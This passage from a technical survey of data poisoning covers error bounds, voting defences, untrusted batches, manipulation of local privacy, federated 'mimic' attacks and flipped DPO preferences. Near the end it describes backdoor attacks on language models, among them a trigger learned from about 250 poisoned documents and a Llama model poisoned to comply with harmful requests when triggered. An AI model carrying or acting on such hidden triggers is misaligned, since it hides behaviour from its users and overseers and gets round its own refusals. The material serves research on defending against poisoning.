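Without knowing the target, the attacker could erase only about two of the rare points, which would affect few test inputs. The factor d arises because an attacker who knows the target can erase whichever rare point matters for it, so all of them are vulnerable.

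To defend against this, Hanneke and colleagues split the training set into about 7εn groups, train a separate classifier on each, and let the classifiers vote. A false sample can affect only the group it is in, so the attacker controls at most about one group in seven. With a million samples and ε = 0.001, there are 7,000 groups of about 143 samples, and the attacker can affect at most 1,000 of them. For d = 10, a good learner has an expected error of at most 7% on a group of this size. The attack can succeed only on test points where at least a sixth of the groups would have been wrong even without it. By Markov's inequality, these make up at most six times 7%, or 42%, of all test points. The general bound is 42dε. The learner can also use the size of the majority to calculate how many samples an attacker would have had to replace to change a particular answer.

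### When no rule is perfect

Targeted attacks do more harm when even the best rule makes mistakes. For example, a learner sees n tosses of a coin with an unknown bias and has to predict one more toss. The attacker knows the result of that toss and may change some of the n tosses before the learner sees them.

A deterministic learner must switch from predicting tails to predicting heads as the number of heads increases. If the coin's bias puts the data near that switch, random variation of about √n tosses decides the prediction. An attacker who can change somewhat more than √n tosses can therefore push the learner to the wrong side nearly every time. Hanneke and colleagues prove that such an attack forces any deterministic learner to err at least twice as often as the best rule, which for a fair coin means almost always.

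Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) found something similar for classifiers in general in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*. If a learner already has a non-negligible chance of failing on a chosen test point, an attacker can make that failure almost certain by replacing about √n of its n training samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Every replacement has a correct label, so the only thing wrong with the poisoned data set is which samples it contains. This doesn't conflict with the bound of 42dε, because a vote among thousands of groups makes failure exponentially unlikely on most test points, and the theorem does not apply to those.

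The learner can protect itself against the coin attack by picking 1/ε tosses at random and predicting their majority outcome. On average, only about one of these tosses is false, while overturning the majority typically takes about √(1/ε) changes. However, using a smaller sample makes the prediction less accurate by about √ε. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) show in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that √ε is the best possible order for a coin, and that for a class of VC dimension d the excess error over the best rule is of order √(dε), up to logarithms.

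The lower bound relies on the fact that any competent learner must go from mostly predicting tails to mostly predicting heads as the coin's bias rises from ½ − √ε to ½ + √ε. This interval contains about 1/√ε steps of width 2ε, so in at least one step the probability of predicting heads rises by about √ε or more. The attacker sets the coin's bias in the middle of that step, then alters the data to imitate a coin at whichever end makes the known outcome harder to predict. With d equally common coins, each contributes 1/d of the data, so an attacker who can alter a fraction ε of the whole data set can alter a fraction dε of the target coin's data, and the bound becomes √(dε). The biases must be drawn independently at random, or the learner could use the other coins to infer the target coin's bias.

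For a general finite class of m rules, the learner picks a rule at random, with probability proportional to e^(−tL), where L is the rule's error on the training set and t controls how strongly the learner favours accurate rules. False samples can change L by at most ε, which changes each probability by a factor of at most e^(2tε). A small t therefore makes the choice stable, but it can raise the expected error on the training set by as much as (log m)/t. Setting t = √((log m)/ε) makes both effects of order √(ε log m). Chornomaz and colleagues then reduce a class of VC dimension d to a finite one by choosing representative rules.

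Chornomaz and colleagues show how to convert any randomised learner into one that has the same guarantee even when the attacker sees its random numbers. They also show that, for each learner, there is a fixed data source on which the excess error returns to order √(dε) at infinitely many sample sizes, so adding data does not reliably remove this error.

For a linear classifier with nine features, d is 10. With 0.1% false data and all constants set to 1, the rates are:

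| Attack | Order of the error | At d = 10, ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, some rule is perfect | ε | 0.001 |
| Targeted, some rule is perfect | dε | 0.01 |
| Targeted, no rule is perfect | √(dε), on top of the best rule's error | 0.1 |

These are only orders of magnitude. The proved bounds for the targeted attack with a perfect rule run from 0.0003 to 0.42. Without a perfect rule, the proved lower bound is 0.003, and the upper bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing at these values. The rates are more useful for showing how the error changes with the attacker's budget. Cutting ε to a quarter cuts dε to a quarter but only halves √(dε).

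### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a general rule for how much poison a learner can tolerate. For a given test input, let n be the smallest number of clean samples from which some learner can predict the most likely label with good probability. The conjecture is that an attacker who knows the clean data distribution can reduce any learner to guessing by inserting or removing on the order of N/n samples in a training set of N. If a task takes 500 clean samples to learn, a training set of 50,000 could withstand on the order of 100 poisoned samples. The intuition is that a random group of 500 samples would then contain about one poisoned sample.

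The lower bound in this conjecture is a theorem. A defence called Deep Partition Aggregation splits the training samples into groups, trains a learner on each and takes a vote. Each false sample can change at most one vote. If 80 of 100 learners vote for the right label and 10 for the runner-up, the attacker needs about 35 false samples to change the outcome. With N samples split into N/n groups, the tolerance is therefore at least of order N/n whenever the learners are accurate enough to produce a clear majority. The upper bound, that no defence can do better by more than a constant factor, is still conjectured.

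Wang and colleagues prove this for two simple tasks. In the first, there are k kinds of input and k labels, and the learner has to match each label to its kind, which takes on the order of k samples. The attacker picks a label at random and swaps it with the test input's correct label throughout the training set, changing about two samples in k. The altered training set is exactly what another labelling would have produced, so a learner that treats all labels alike can only guess. In the second task, the learner must memorise unrelated labels for m inputs, which takes on the order of m samples. The attacker has to tamper only with the samples that show the test input, about one in m.

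The more general argument compares two data sources at total variation distance t, for which the correct predictions differ. A learner needs at least on the order of 1/t clean samples to tell the sources apart. An attacker can turn N samples from one source into N samples from the other by changing tN of them on average. If 1/t samples were also enough for the learner, n would be 1/t and the conjecture would follow.

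But 1/t samples are enough only when a single informative sample nearly determines the answer. When every sample is weak evidence, the learner needs on the order of 1/t², and the conjecture as stated fails. For example, if an input's label is positive 51% of the time, about 10,000 clean samples identify the more common label with an error rate of 2%. With a million samples, the conjectured lethal dose would be of order 100. But positive labels lead by about 20,000, and the attacker has to overturn that lead about half the time to reduce a majority vote to guessing. This takes around 10,000 false samples on average, about 100 times the conjectured dose, and the ratio grows without limit as the labels get closer to 50:50.

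The same gap affects a third case, in which the inputs of each class are Gaussian. Wang and colleagues show that with k classes, poisoning on the order of tN/k samples is enough, where t is small if the test input is almost equally far from the two nearest class centres. They also show that n is at least of order k/t. To confirm the conjecture, n would have to be at most of that order, but when t is small it is at least of order k/t². The proof therefore supports the conjecture only when the test input is clearly nearer to one centre.

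The conjectured scaling fits much better when error is averaged over test points. If the class contains a perfect rule, a clean learner needs n of order d/a samples to reach error a. Hanneke and colleagues show that a targeted attacker can force that error with a contamination rate of order a/d, which amounts to N/n samples. If the class has no perfect rule, n is of order d/a², and Chornomaz and colleagues' result gives a rate of order a²/d, up to logarithmic factors, which is again N/n samples. This is compatible with the 51% example because the attacker in their proof knows the outcome and only has to sway an undecided learner rather than overturn a clear majority.

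A defender may be able to strengthen a voting defence by using classifiers that learn from fewer samples. The defender can then form more groups, and the attacker has to corrupt more of them. Wang and colleagues tried this with data augmentation, which creates altered copies of the training images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, augmented classifiers were as accurate as ordinary ones trained on twice as much data, and the number of poisoned samples that the vote could provably withstand roughly doubled. On a set of German traffic signs, augmented classifiers needed only a quarter to a third as much data as ordinary ones, and the number of poisoned samples the vote could provably withstand more than tripled.

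## Data grouped by source

The voting defences for classifiers split a training set into groups at random. Much data already comes in groups, because one phone, sensor or hospital contributes many records. An attacker who controls some of the contributors has to fill whole groups with false data, and a group provides much more evidence about its source than a single record does. From here on, ε is the share of groups that are false, and m is the number of samples in each group.

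### How a group gives away its source

Suppose two coins land heads 49% and 51% of the time. In m tosses, the expected numbers of heads differ by 0.02m, while each count has a standard deviation of about √m/2, so the difference measured in standard deviations grows like √m. The total variation distance between a group of m tosses from one coin and a group from the other grows at the same rate until it gets close to 1.

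| Tosses per group m | TV between groups | False groups needed to hide which coin is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 25 | 0.08 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.16 | 14% |
| 400 | 0.31 | 24% |
| 2,500 | 0.68 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 0.95 | 49% |

The last column applies the threshold for Huber contamination, TV = ε/(1 − ε), to whole groups. An attacker who controls 2% of the contributors can prevent a learner who pools all the tosses from identifying the true coin. If each contributor supplies 2,500 tosses and the learner knows who supplied which, the attacker needs to control 41%.

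For Gaussian data, the learner can replace each group of m samples with its average, which has variance 1/m. The problem is then the same as before, but with a standard deviation √m times smaller. At ε = 0.1, the error floor drops from 0.14 to 0.14/√m, or 0.014 for groups of 100. Ng, Berrett and Yu (2026) prove in *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination* that the contamination term in the squared error is of order ε²/m, up to logarithmic factors.

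Grouping also helps against a single secret rival. With a million ungrouped samples and ε = 0.3, the learner struggled to separate true means 0.15 apart. If the same samples come in 10,000 groups of 100, the distance at which it struggles falls to about 0.032, and the effective sample size rises from 46 to about 1,000.

Grouping data by source does not help against the swap between two known candidates. The channel argument applies to groups as well as single samples, so at most a fraction (1 − 2ε)² of the information survives in either case. A few large groups are worse than many scattered false samples. Suppose each of ten contributors is false with probability 0.3. Even if the learner can tell exactly which candidate generated each group, it picks the wrong candidate about 10% of the time, because the false contributors sometimes equal or outnumber the honest ones.

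When contributors supply different amounts of data, Ng and colleagues find that the most informative set of contributors who gave similar amounts determines the best possible error, up to logarithmic factors. Suppose 100 million people give one record each and 1,000 people give 1,000 records each, and 10% of the people in each group supply false data. With constants set to 1, the squared error is about 0.01 using only the small contributors' records and 0.00001 using only the large contributors' records. The learner can therefore discard the small contributors' records, which are 99% of the data, with almost no loss of accuracy.

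### Learning from untrusted batches

*Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) introduced this problem for distributions over d categories. Its example is a phone keyboard that learns which word a typo stands for. No single user types enough to settle this, and some users may want to sabotage the suggestions. Each honest group comes from a distribution within TV distance η of the target, which allows for small differences between users. The attacker sees all the honest groups before filling the false ones.

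A learner who pools the samples can be wrong by ε. Qiao and Valiant prove that, for small ε, the best possible error is of order

η + ε/√m

even with infinitely many groups. Larger groups reduce only the second term. If honest contributors really do differ, more data from each of them does not make the difference go away.

Two coins are enough to prove the lower bound. As in the worst case of Huber contamination, the attacker supplies the outcomes that the rival coin would produce more often than the true one. The resulting false groups are hardly outliers. If the true coin lands heads 49% of the time and m = 100, a false group has about 56 heads on average, and roughly one honest group in ten has at least that many.

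Qiao and Valiant give two algorithms that reach the lower bound on error, but both are far too slow for general use. One estimates the probability of every possible set of categories from the counts in each group, then looks for a distribution consistent with all the estimates. With 100 categories, it would have to estimate about 10³⁰ probabilities.

Their other algorithm conditions on the samples within each group. Either the false groups have nearly the right frequencies overall, in which case they do little harm, or some category is rarer in them than in the honest groups. In the second case, keeping only the groups whose first sample belongs to that category lowers the contamination rate. The learner doesn't know which category to use, so it tries them all, repeats the step on later samples, and builds a list of candidate distributions. One candidate is within order ε/m of the truth,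 which is better than the floor, but the learner can't tell which one. Choosing the candidate that best fits the data brings the guarantee back to ε/√m. This method takes time exponential in m and requires η = 0.

### Reaching the floor efficiently

Practical algorithms arrived in 2019. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) uses the predictable variation among honest groups. For any set S of categories with probability p(S), the share of an honest group's m samples that falls in S has variance p(S)(1 − p(S))/m. False groups that shift the average share by much also raise the variance across groups above the value expected from that average.

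Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Find a set S for which the observed and predicted variances disagree strongly. Semidefinite programming, a standard optimisation method, finds one with at least 56% of the largest possible disagreement, without checking all 2^d sets.
2. Delete groups at random, favouring those whose share in S is far from the median. Each deleted group is false with probability at least 95%.
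3. Stop when no set shows a large disagreement, and average the remaining groups.

The error is of order ε√(log(1/ε)/m). Ignoring constants, this is about 1.5 times the floor at ε = 0.1 and 2.1 times the floor at ε = 0.01. The proved constant is large, however, so at ε = 0.1 the guarantee improves on pooling the data only when each group has more than about 5,800 samples.

The simulation results were much better than that. With 1,000 samples per group and 200 categories, the algorithm ran in a fraction of a second on a laptop. It did nearly as well as an oracle that knew which groups were false, and still gave good estimates when 49% of the groups were false. Jain and Orlitsky drew the false groups from rival distributions at various distances from the truth and reported the worst case. The most harmful rival was at an intermediate distance, because distant rivals were easy to detect and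 very close ones barely moved the estimate. This is the mimic attack applied to groups, and the attacker's options narrow as m grows. However, the data were synthetic, and an attacker could try a cleverer strategy than using one fixed rival.

Chen, Li and Moitra (2019), in *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, independently developed another method, which searches for a large subset of groups whose higher moments look like those of honest data. Checking moments up to order t gives an error of order ε^(1 − 1/t) · √(t/m). For t = 4 and ε = 0.01, this is about six times the floor if the constants are 1. Increasing t to log(1/ε) matches Jain and Orlitsky's error, but the running time is then no longer polynomial.

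Their approach mainly reduces the number of groups needed. In general this number must grow in proportion to d, which is impractical when the categories are, say, thousands of possible prices. If the distribution has a simple shape, such as a single peak with smoothly falling sides, the number need only grow as a power of log d. In *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches*, Chen, Li and Moitra (2020) combine this saving with Jain and Orlitsky's variance test to get both the better error and a polynomial running time.

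| Algorithm | Order of the error when η = 0 | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Qiao and Valiant, all sets of categories | ε/√m | exponential in d |
| Qiao and Valiant, conditioning | ε/√m | exponential in m |
| Chen, Li and Moitra, 2019 | ε^(1 − 1/t) · √(t/m) | polynomial for fixed t |
| Jain and Orlitsky | ε√(log(1/ε)/m) | polynomial |
| Chen, Li and Moitra, 2020 | ε√(log(1/ε)/m) | polynomial, with fewer groups for simple shapes |

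Fast algorithms may be unable to avoid the remaining logarithmic factor. *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (Kamath, Majid and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm based on statistical queries can improve on the order ε√(log(1/ε)/m) with polynomial resources, once m is at least log(1/ε). This doesn't rule out an improvement by other kinds of algorithms.

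Kamath and colleagues also turn their robust estimator into a private one. An estimate that tolerates some false groups changes little when one person's whole group changes, so a trusted collector can hide any one person's data by adding a modest amount of noise.

### When randomised reports magnify false ones

Without a trusted collector, people can use local differential privacy. It has the opposite effect to grouping because it is meant to make everyone's reports look alike.

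Suppose a survey asks a yes-or-no question with privacy parameter λ = 0.1. Each person tells the truth with probability e^λ/(e^λ + 1), about 52.5%, and otherwise gives the opposite answer. The TV distance between a population with 40% yes and one with 60% yes is 0.2, but the distance between their reports is 0.01. An attacker who controls 1% of the reports can make the two populations indistinguishable. With just under 5%, the attacker can hide the difference between a population that is all yes and one that is all no.

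The damage comes from the collector's correction for the randomisation. The collector counts yes as +1 and no as −1 and multiplies the average report by about 20, which also multiplies the effect of false reports by 20. If 1% of people always send "yes" and the others are evenly split, the estimate is 60% yes. If the same people lied about their answers but followed the randomisation, the estimate would be 50.5%.

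A cleverer protocol cannot avoid this. Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, prove that for a yes-or-no question and n people, every non-interactive protocol has a worst-case error of at least order

(1/λ) · (1/√n + ε)

when λ is small. Their proof uses the fact that anyone can simulate any such private report by further processing the simple randomised answer above. An attack on the simple protocol therefore works on all of them. The attack itself only has a random set of people report "yes". Each of them sends a message that a great many honest people also send, so the collector has nothing to filter.

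With d categories, the contamination part of the error grows to order ε√d/λ, up to a logarithmic factor. For a dictionary of 10,000 words and λ = 1, the estimate would be worthless if about 1% of participants were false and the constants are 1. In the most obvious extension of the yes-or-no method, each person sends one randomised bit per word, and the error can reach εd/λ. Cheu and colleagues identify protocols that compress each report to a single bit and come close to the lower bound.

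The damage depends on when the falsification happens. Li and colleagues assume it comes before the randomisation, so that false participants run the protocol correctly on false data. False participants must then make up 17% of the total to hide the difference between 40% and 60% answering yes, the same share as without privacy. For estimating means, densities and medians, Li and colleagues find procedures whose error is of the same order as the larger of the privacy error and the contamination error, so neither magnifies the other.

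Cheu and colleagues therefore recommend either enforcing the local randomisation, for example by having participants' devices prove which software they run, or replacing it with cryptographic methods. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation* (2025) mentions defences that leave the protocol in place, including tuning the privacy parameter, normalising the estimated frequencies, and detecting fake users from the pattern of their reports. Detection may catch clumsy attackers, but the lower bound still applies to any collector that uses detection.

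Grouped data can also be made private. In the setting of Ng and colleagues, each of K contributors adds noise to one summary of m records. The squared error then has terms of order 1/(mK) from sampling, 1/(m²Kλ²) from privacy and ε²/m from contamination. With a thousand contributors of a thousand records each, λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, contamination adds about a hundred times as much error as privacy. This again assumes that the attacker falsifies the data before the noise is added. Ng and colleagues note that when the attacker can alter the randomised reports, as in *Robust Estimation of Discrete Distributions under Local Differential Privacy* (2022), privacy and contamination make each other's effects worse even with grouped data.

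### The mimic attack in federated learning

In federated learning, many participants train one model without sharing their data. In each round, every participant computes a model update from its own data and sends it to a server, which averages the updates. A false participant can send anything, so researchers have proposed replacing the average with a robust rule such as the median.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, propose an attack on these rules that they also call "mimic". All the false participants copy one honest participant's update. The update itself is genuine, and the attack falsifies only the number of participants who appear to have sent it. Apart from the name, it has little in common with the 2016 attack of Beatson and colleagues, in which the attacker invents samples from a rival hypothesis and needs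 to know only the hypothesis class. The federated attacker has to see an honest participant's updates.

If all participants have similar data, their updates are similar and copying one of them does little. Karimireddy and colleagues report that the robust rules kept their accuracy in that case and lost it only when participants' data differed. When the data differed, the attack worked even with a small share of false participants.

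In a hypothetical example, each participant sends an update that is a single number. Of 20 honest participants, 11 send −1 and 9 send +1, so the honest average is −0.1. The median is −1, which is already a bad summary because it ignores a large minority. If five false participants then copy one of the +1 updates, the average moves to 0.12, but the median jumps to +1. The median is used to ignore unusual updates, but here it ignores honest participants, and the attacker chooses which ones. More data per participant would not help, because the differences between updates come from what they describe, not from chance.

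The proposed repair, bucketing, makes the updates more alike before the server applies the robust rule. The server shuffles the updates, averages them in small buckets of size s, and applies the rule to the bucket averages. In the example, with buckets of two, most buckets contain two opposite updates, and the median is 0 in more than 99% of shuffles, only 0.1 from the honest average.

But one false participant can spoil a whole bucket. With five false participants out of 25 and buckets of two, the attacker can control up to 5 of the 13 buckets. With buckets of three, that rises to 5 of 9, a majority. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) shows that bucketing can multiply the share of false inputs by the bucket size, s, and that an unlucky shuffle may leave the updates no more alike. It proposes nearest-neighbour mixing instead, which replaces each update with an average of the updates closest to it.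 In the paper's experiments, this estimated the average of the honest updates more accurately than bucketing throughout training.

Mimic can still do damage when either repair is used. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) tested five attacks against four robust rules, and mimic was often the most damaging, whether the server used bucketing, nearest-neighbour mixing or no repair. The paper used a more selective version of mimic, which copies an honest outlier that has other honest updates around it, so that the copies are harder to spot.

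*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) combined six attacks, including mimic, in a system of 25 participants. Every rule lost accuracy as the participants' data grew less alike, and lost more when the number of false participants rose from 6 to 12. Only one or two of the false participants used mimic in each test, so the results are better evidence of the difficulty of differing data than of the effect of mimic.

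## What experiments on trained models show

The bounds describe the best possible learner, and many of the procedures that achieve them are far too slow for images or text. A neural network trained in the usual way could do worse. An experimenter can measure the effective sample size directly by training the network on contaminated data, then on clean data sets of several sizes, and finding the clean size that gives the same accuracy. Few studies do this, so most of the evidence is indirect.

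### Random labels and larger data sets

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added varying numbers of randomly labelled ones for each. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a small convolutional network reached 91% accuracy with 100 random labels per clean one. A larger network reached 85% on CIFAR-10 with 10 random labels per clean one. On ImageNet, with 5 per clean one, the right answer was among the network's top five predictions 70% of the time. If every random label counts as false, these contamination rates are 99%, 91% and 83%. The networks can learn even when far more than half the labels are false because the random labels are spread over all the classes, so the correct label is still the most common one.

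More data made up for the noise. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels at α = 10 and 10,000 at α = 50, or 22,000 and 510,000 images in total. Random labels are false data from a source that does not depend on the truth, so the formulas for a known source apply. They predict that the number of clean labels must grow by a factor of 3.7 to 4.6, depending on how ambiguous the clean images are. The measured factor was 5, which is a good match given that the thresholds were read off accuracy curves. Because both data sets were contaminated, the comparison supports the predicted growth but does not give an effective sample size.

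Three variations on the experiment also fit the theory:

- When the added images came from CIFAR-100, a similar set with other categories, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only about half as much. Adding pure visual noise did no appreciable harm. False samples that the learner can recognise should cost nothing when the number of clean ones is fixed.
- With 20 random labels per clean one on MNIST, concentrating the false labels on particular classes made little difference until the most common false label was about as common as the correct one. At that point, the theory says, no amount of data would help.
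- When Rolnick and colleagues replaced the random labels with their average effect on the loss, accuracy did not fall as α rose. The harm therefore came from random fluctuation, which larger batches and larger data sets average out.

A newer study fits an effective sample size directly. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, trained one model to translate English into German and another to predict the next word of English web text. The translation model had about 133 million parameters and saw 0.5, 1 or 2 million sentence pairs. The other saw 0.1, 1 or 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). In each case, they damaged between 0% and 50% of the samples, at seven levels, by replacing half the tokens in a damaged sample with blanks (for translation) or random tokens (for web text). They then fitted the test loss, apart from a constant, to

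B / (D^β · Q^γ)

where D is the size of the data set and Q the share of undamaged samples. The fitted γ was 0.17 for translation and 0.40 for web text. Subramanyam and colleagues conclude that the models are more robust than theory predicts, since the theory they cite has exponents of 1 or more.

That comparison mixes up two exponents. The theoretical exponent describes how the effective size of the data set depends on Q, while γ describes how the loss depends on Q. Because the loss changes only as the size to the power β, the effective size is D · Q^(γ/β). The fitted values of β are 0.25 and 0.40, so the exponents to compare with theory are about 0.69 and 1.01. The table shows the corresponding effective sample sizes as a share of the full data set, along with the theoretical limit for random flips of a two-class label.

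| Share of samples damaged | Translation | Web text | Label flips at the same rate, in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 90% | 64% |
| 30% | 78% | 70% | 16% |
| 50% | 62% | 50% | 0% |

For web text, the result is almost exactly what discarding the damaged samples would give, even though half of the tokens in them were genuine. The damaged translation pairs kept some value, perhaps because, as Subramanyam and colleagues suggest, the surviving words still show how the two languages correspond. Neither result conflicts with the much steeper loss from label flips, because random tokens aren't evidence for a rival hypothesis, so the factor (1 − 2ε)² doesn't apply to them.

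### Flipped preferences

Language models also learn from comparisons. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each training example is a pair of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as preferred. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. In a flipped pair, the wrong answer is marked, so the pair is evidence for the opposite preference.

When some preference pairs are flipped, ordinary DPO has a bias that more data does not remove. According to *ROPO* (2024), if people prefer an answer with probability P and a share ε of the pairs is flipped, the best-fitting model learns a probability of P + (1 − 2P)ε. With P = 0.9 and ε = 0.4, that is 0.58. The model still ranks the two answers correctly, but DPO adjusts it in proportion to the log-odds of the preference. These fall from 2.2 to 0.32, so the model makes only about 15% of the adjustment it should.

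Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, remove the bias with a corrected loss:

[ (1 − ε) · loss(pair as marked) − ε · loss(pair reversed) ] / (1 − 2ε)

Like the corrected loss for a known source, this loss equals the clean loss on average but fluctuates more. The bound on the error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), and the number of pairs that guarantees a given accuracy grows by the square of that factor, as it does for flipped class labels. This result holds for models whose log-probabilities are linear in the parameters. For neural networks, the bound has a further term that does not shrink with more data.

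They tested the method on GPT-2 large, a small language model by current standards, which had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. It trained on 10,000 preference pairs, 40% of them flipped, and a separate sentiment classifier scored the results from 0 to 1. After 1,000 training steps the average scores were:

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, clean pairs | 0.99 |
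| Ordinary DPO, flipped pairs | 0.88 |
| DPO with softened labels, flipped pairs | 0.83 |
| DPO with the corrected loss, flipped pairs | 0.99 |

At ε = 0.4, 10,000 flipped pairs should in theory be equivalent to about 400 clean ones, yet training with the corrected loss seems to have done no worse than training on clean pairs. The task was probably too easy to show a difference. Training on clean pairs had already reached 0.99 after 200 steps, when the model had seen only 3,200 pairs, so there was almost no room to improve. If 400 clean pairs are also enough to reach 0.99, the result is consistent with the theory. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues did not train on 400 clean pairs, or on any second data-set size, so their experiment shows that the correction works but does not test the rate.

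The score did fall when a separate reward model was trained on the flipped pairs and then used to guide the language model. It was 0.99 with clean pairs, 0.78 with flipped pairs, and 0.94 with flipped pairs and the correction. Again, only one data-set size was tested.

An attacker who chooses which pairs to flip causes a different kind of damage. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) analyses trimmed versions of DPO for this case. Its bounds separate the bias that trimming introduces on clean data from the bias caused by flips that trimming misses. In tests on three public preference data sets, trimming worked well against attackers who flipped the most influential pairs. The guarantees cover only log-linear models.

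### Why some linear classifiers resist poisoning

In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the best known attacks on linear classifiers. The attacker knew the clean data and the training method, and added three false samples for every hundred clean ones, a contamination rate of 2.9%. The results below are for a support vector machine, which penalises a sample more the further it lies on the wrong side of the boundary. "Separation" is the distance between the two classes' averages, measured across the boundary. "Spread" is the standard deviation within a class, and "range" is the width of the region where the attacker may place samples.

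| Data set | Error on clean data | Rise in error, percentage points | Separation / spread | Separation / range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 or 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult (income records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish (photographs) | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (email) | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
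| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Classes that are far apart and tightly grouped resist poisoning, and a low error on clean data does not guarantee safety. (Suya and colleagues calculated the two ratios using only the test samples that the clean classifier got right, which matters mainly for Adult.) They prove a version of this result for two Gaussian classes on a line. The best attack puts all the false samples at the two ends of the permitted range, with the wrong labels. If the range is wide enough, the combined penalty on these samples makes the classifier reverse its direction, and an error rate of 2% becomes 98%. Greater separation relative to the spread makes the reversal harder.

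If the learner chose the linear rule that disagrees with the fewest samples, three false samples per hundred clean ones could raise its error on the clean training data by at most three percentage points. The first three rises in the table are close to that figure, but those for Enron are more than ten times as large. The excess comes from the support vector machine's penalty rather than a shortage of information, because the penalty lets a few distant samples outweigh many ordinary ones.

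On Enron, filters that removed distant samples lowered the error under attack slightly, from 34.8% to 28.8%. Such filters would help less against a mimic attack. When Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships using features from increasingly well-trained networks, the classes moved apart and the attacks became less effective. They describe the relationship as a correlation and leave the cause open. They report a single contamination rate and don't vary the amount of data, so we can learn little about effective sample size from their results.

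### A rare trigger in a large data set

Backdoor attacks seem to contradict the idea that damage depends on the share of false data. In a backdoor attack, the model behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual string of characters. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which the trigger was followed by gibberish. Every model trained with 250 of these documents learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but none trained with 100 did. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model, at its standard amount of data, and 0.00016% for the largest.

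The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 samples. Without the trigger, the model still refused these requests.

The clean data can't dilute this attack because they contain no evidence against it. A model with the backdoor and a model without it make the same predictions on all text that lacks the trigger, so clean documents don't favour either. Only the 250 poisoned documents distinguish the two models, and all of them favour the one with the backdoor. Among documents that contain the trigger, the contamination rate is 100%, however many other documents there are. The contamination limit for classifiers, a/(1 + a), leads to the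 same conclusion. The disputed region here is text with the trigger, and its probability a in honest data is practically zero, so the limit is practically zero too.

Effective sample size measures how much can still be learned from the data about questions that honest samples also address. For ordinary text, 250 documents barely affect it. Even if each percentage point of false data removed about four percentage points of effective sample size, as in the swap, the largest model's effective sample size would fall by less than 0.001%.

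This account predicts that if the trigger also occurred in honest text, the attacker would need more poison as the data set grew. A phrase that occurs in one honest document in a million would appear in about 100 honest documents in a data set of 100 million, and in about 1,000 in a data set of a billion. But the account does not explain why 250 poisoned documents are enough when 100 are not, or why the number is so similar for different model sizes. It also doesn't predict the finding by Souly and colleagues that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Clean text provides no statistical evidence about what should follow the trigger, so the weakening must come from the way networks are trained.

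Later work suggests that a model's size does not protect it. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), attacks succeeded more often as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with no sign of levelling off. The planted behaviour was always a fixed string, and it is unknown whether commands that adapt to the situation would persist equally well.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured general damage by corrupting a share ε of the pretraining tokens and recording the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts clean text. The rise was roughly proportional to ε^a, where a was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time. Neither a smaller effective sample size nor a shift in the fitted parameters explains this alone. If contamination only reduced the effective sample size by a fixed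 multiple of ε, a would be 1 for small ε. If it only shifted the fitted parameters by an amount proportional to ε, a would be 2, because the clean loss is flat at its minimum.

Halder and colleagues attribute the difference to rare features of the data. They solve a regression model in which each sample gives information about one feature and a few samples have very large values. If every feature has many clean samples, these dilute the false ones, but if each has only a few, a single false sample can dominate. For one choice of the distribution's tail, a is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The solution is exact for the regression model, but applying it to language models requires assumptions that they leave to future work to establish. The measurements can't be converted into an effective sample size without a further set of clean runs, because the poisoned and clean models were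 always trained on the same number of tokens.

### Labels from a rival classifier

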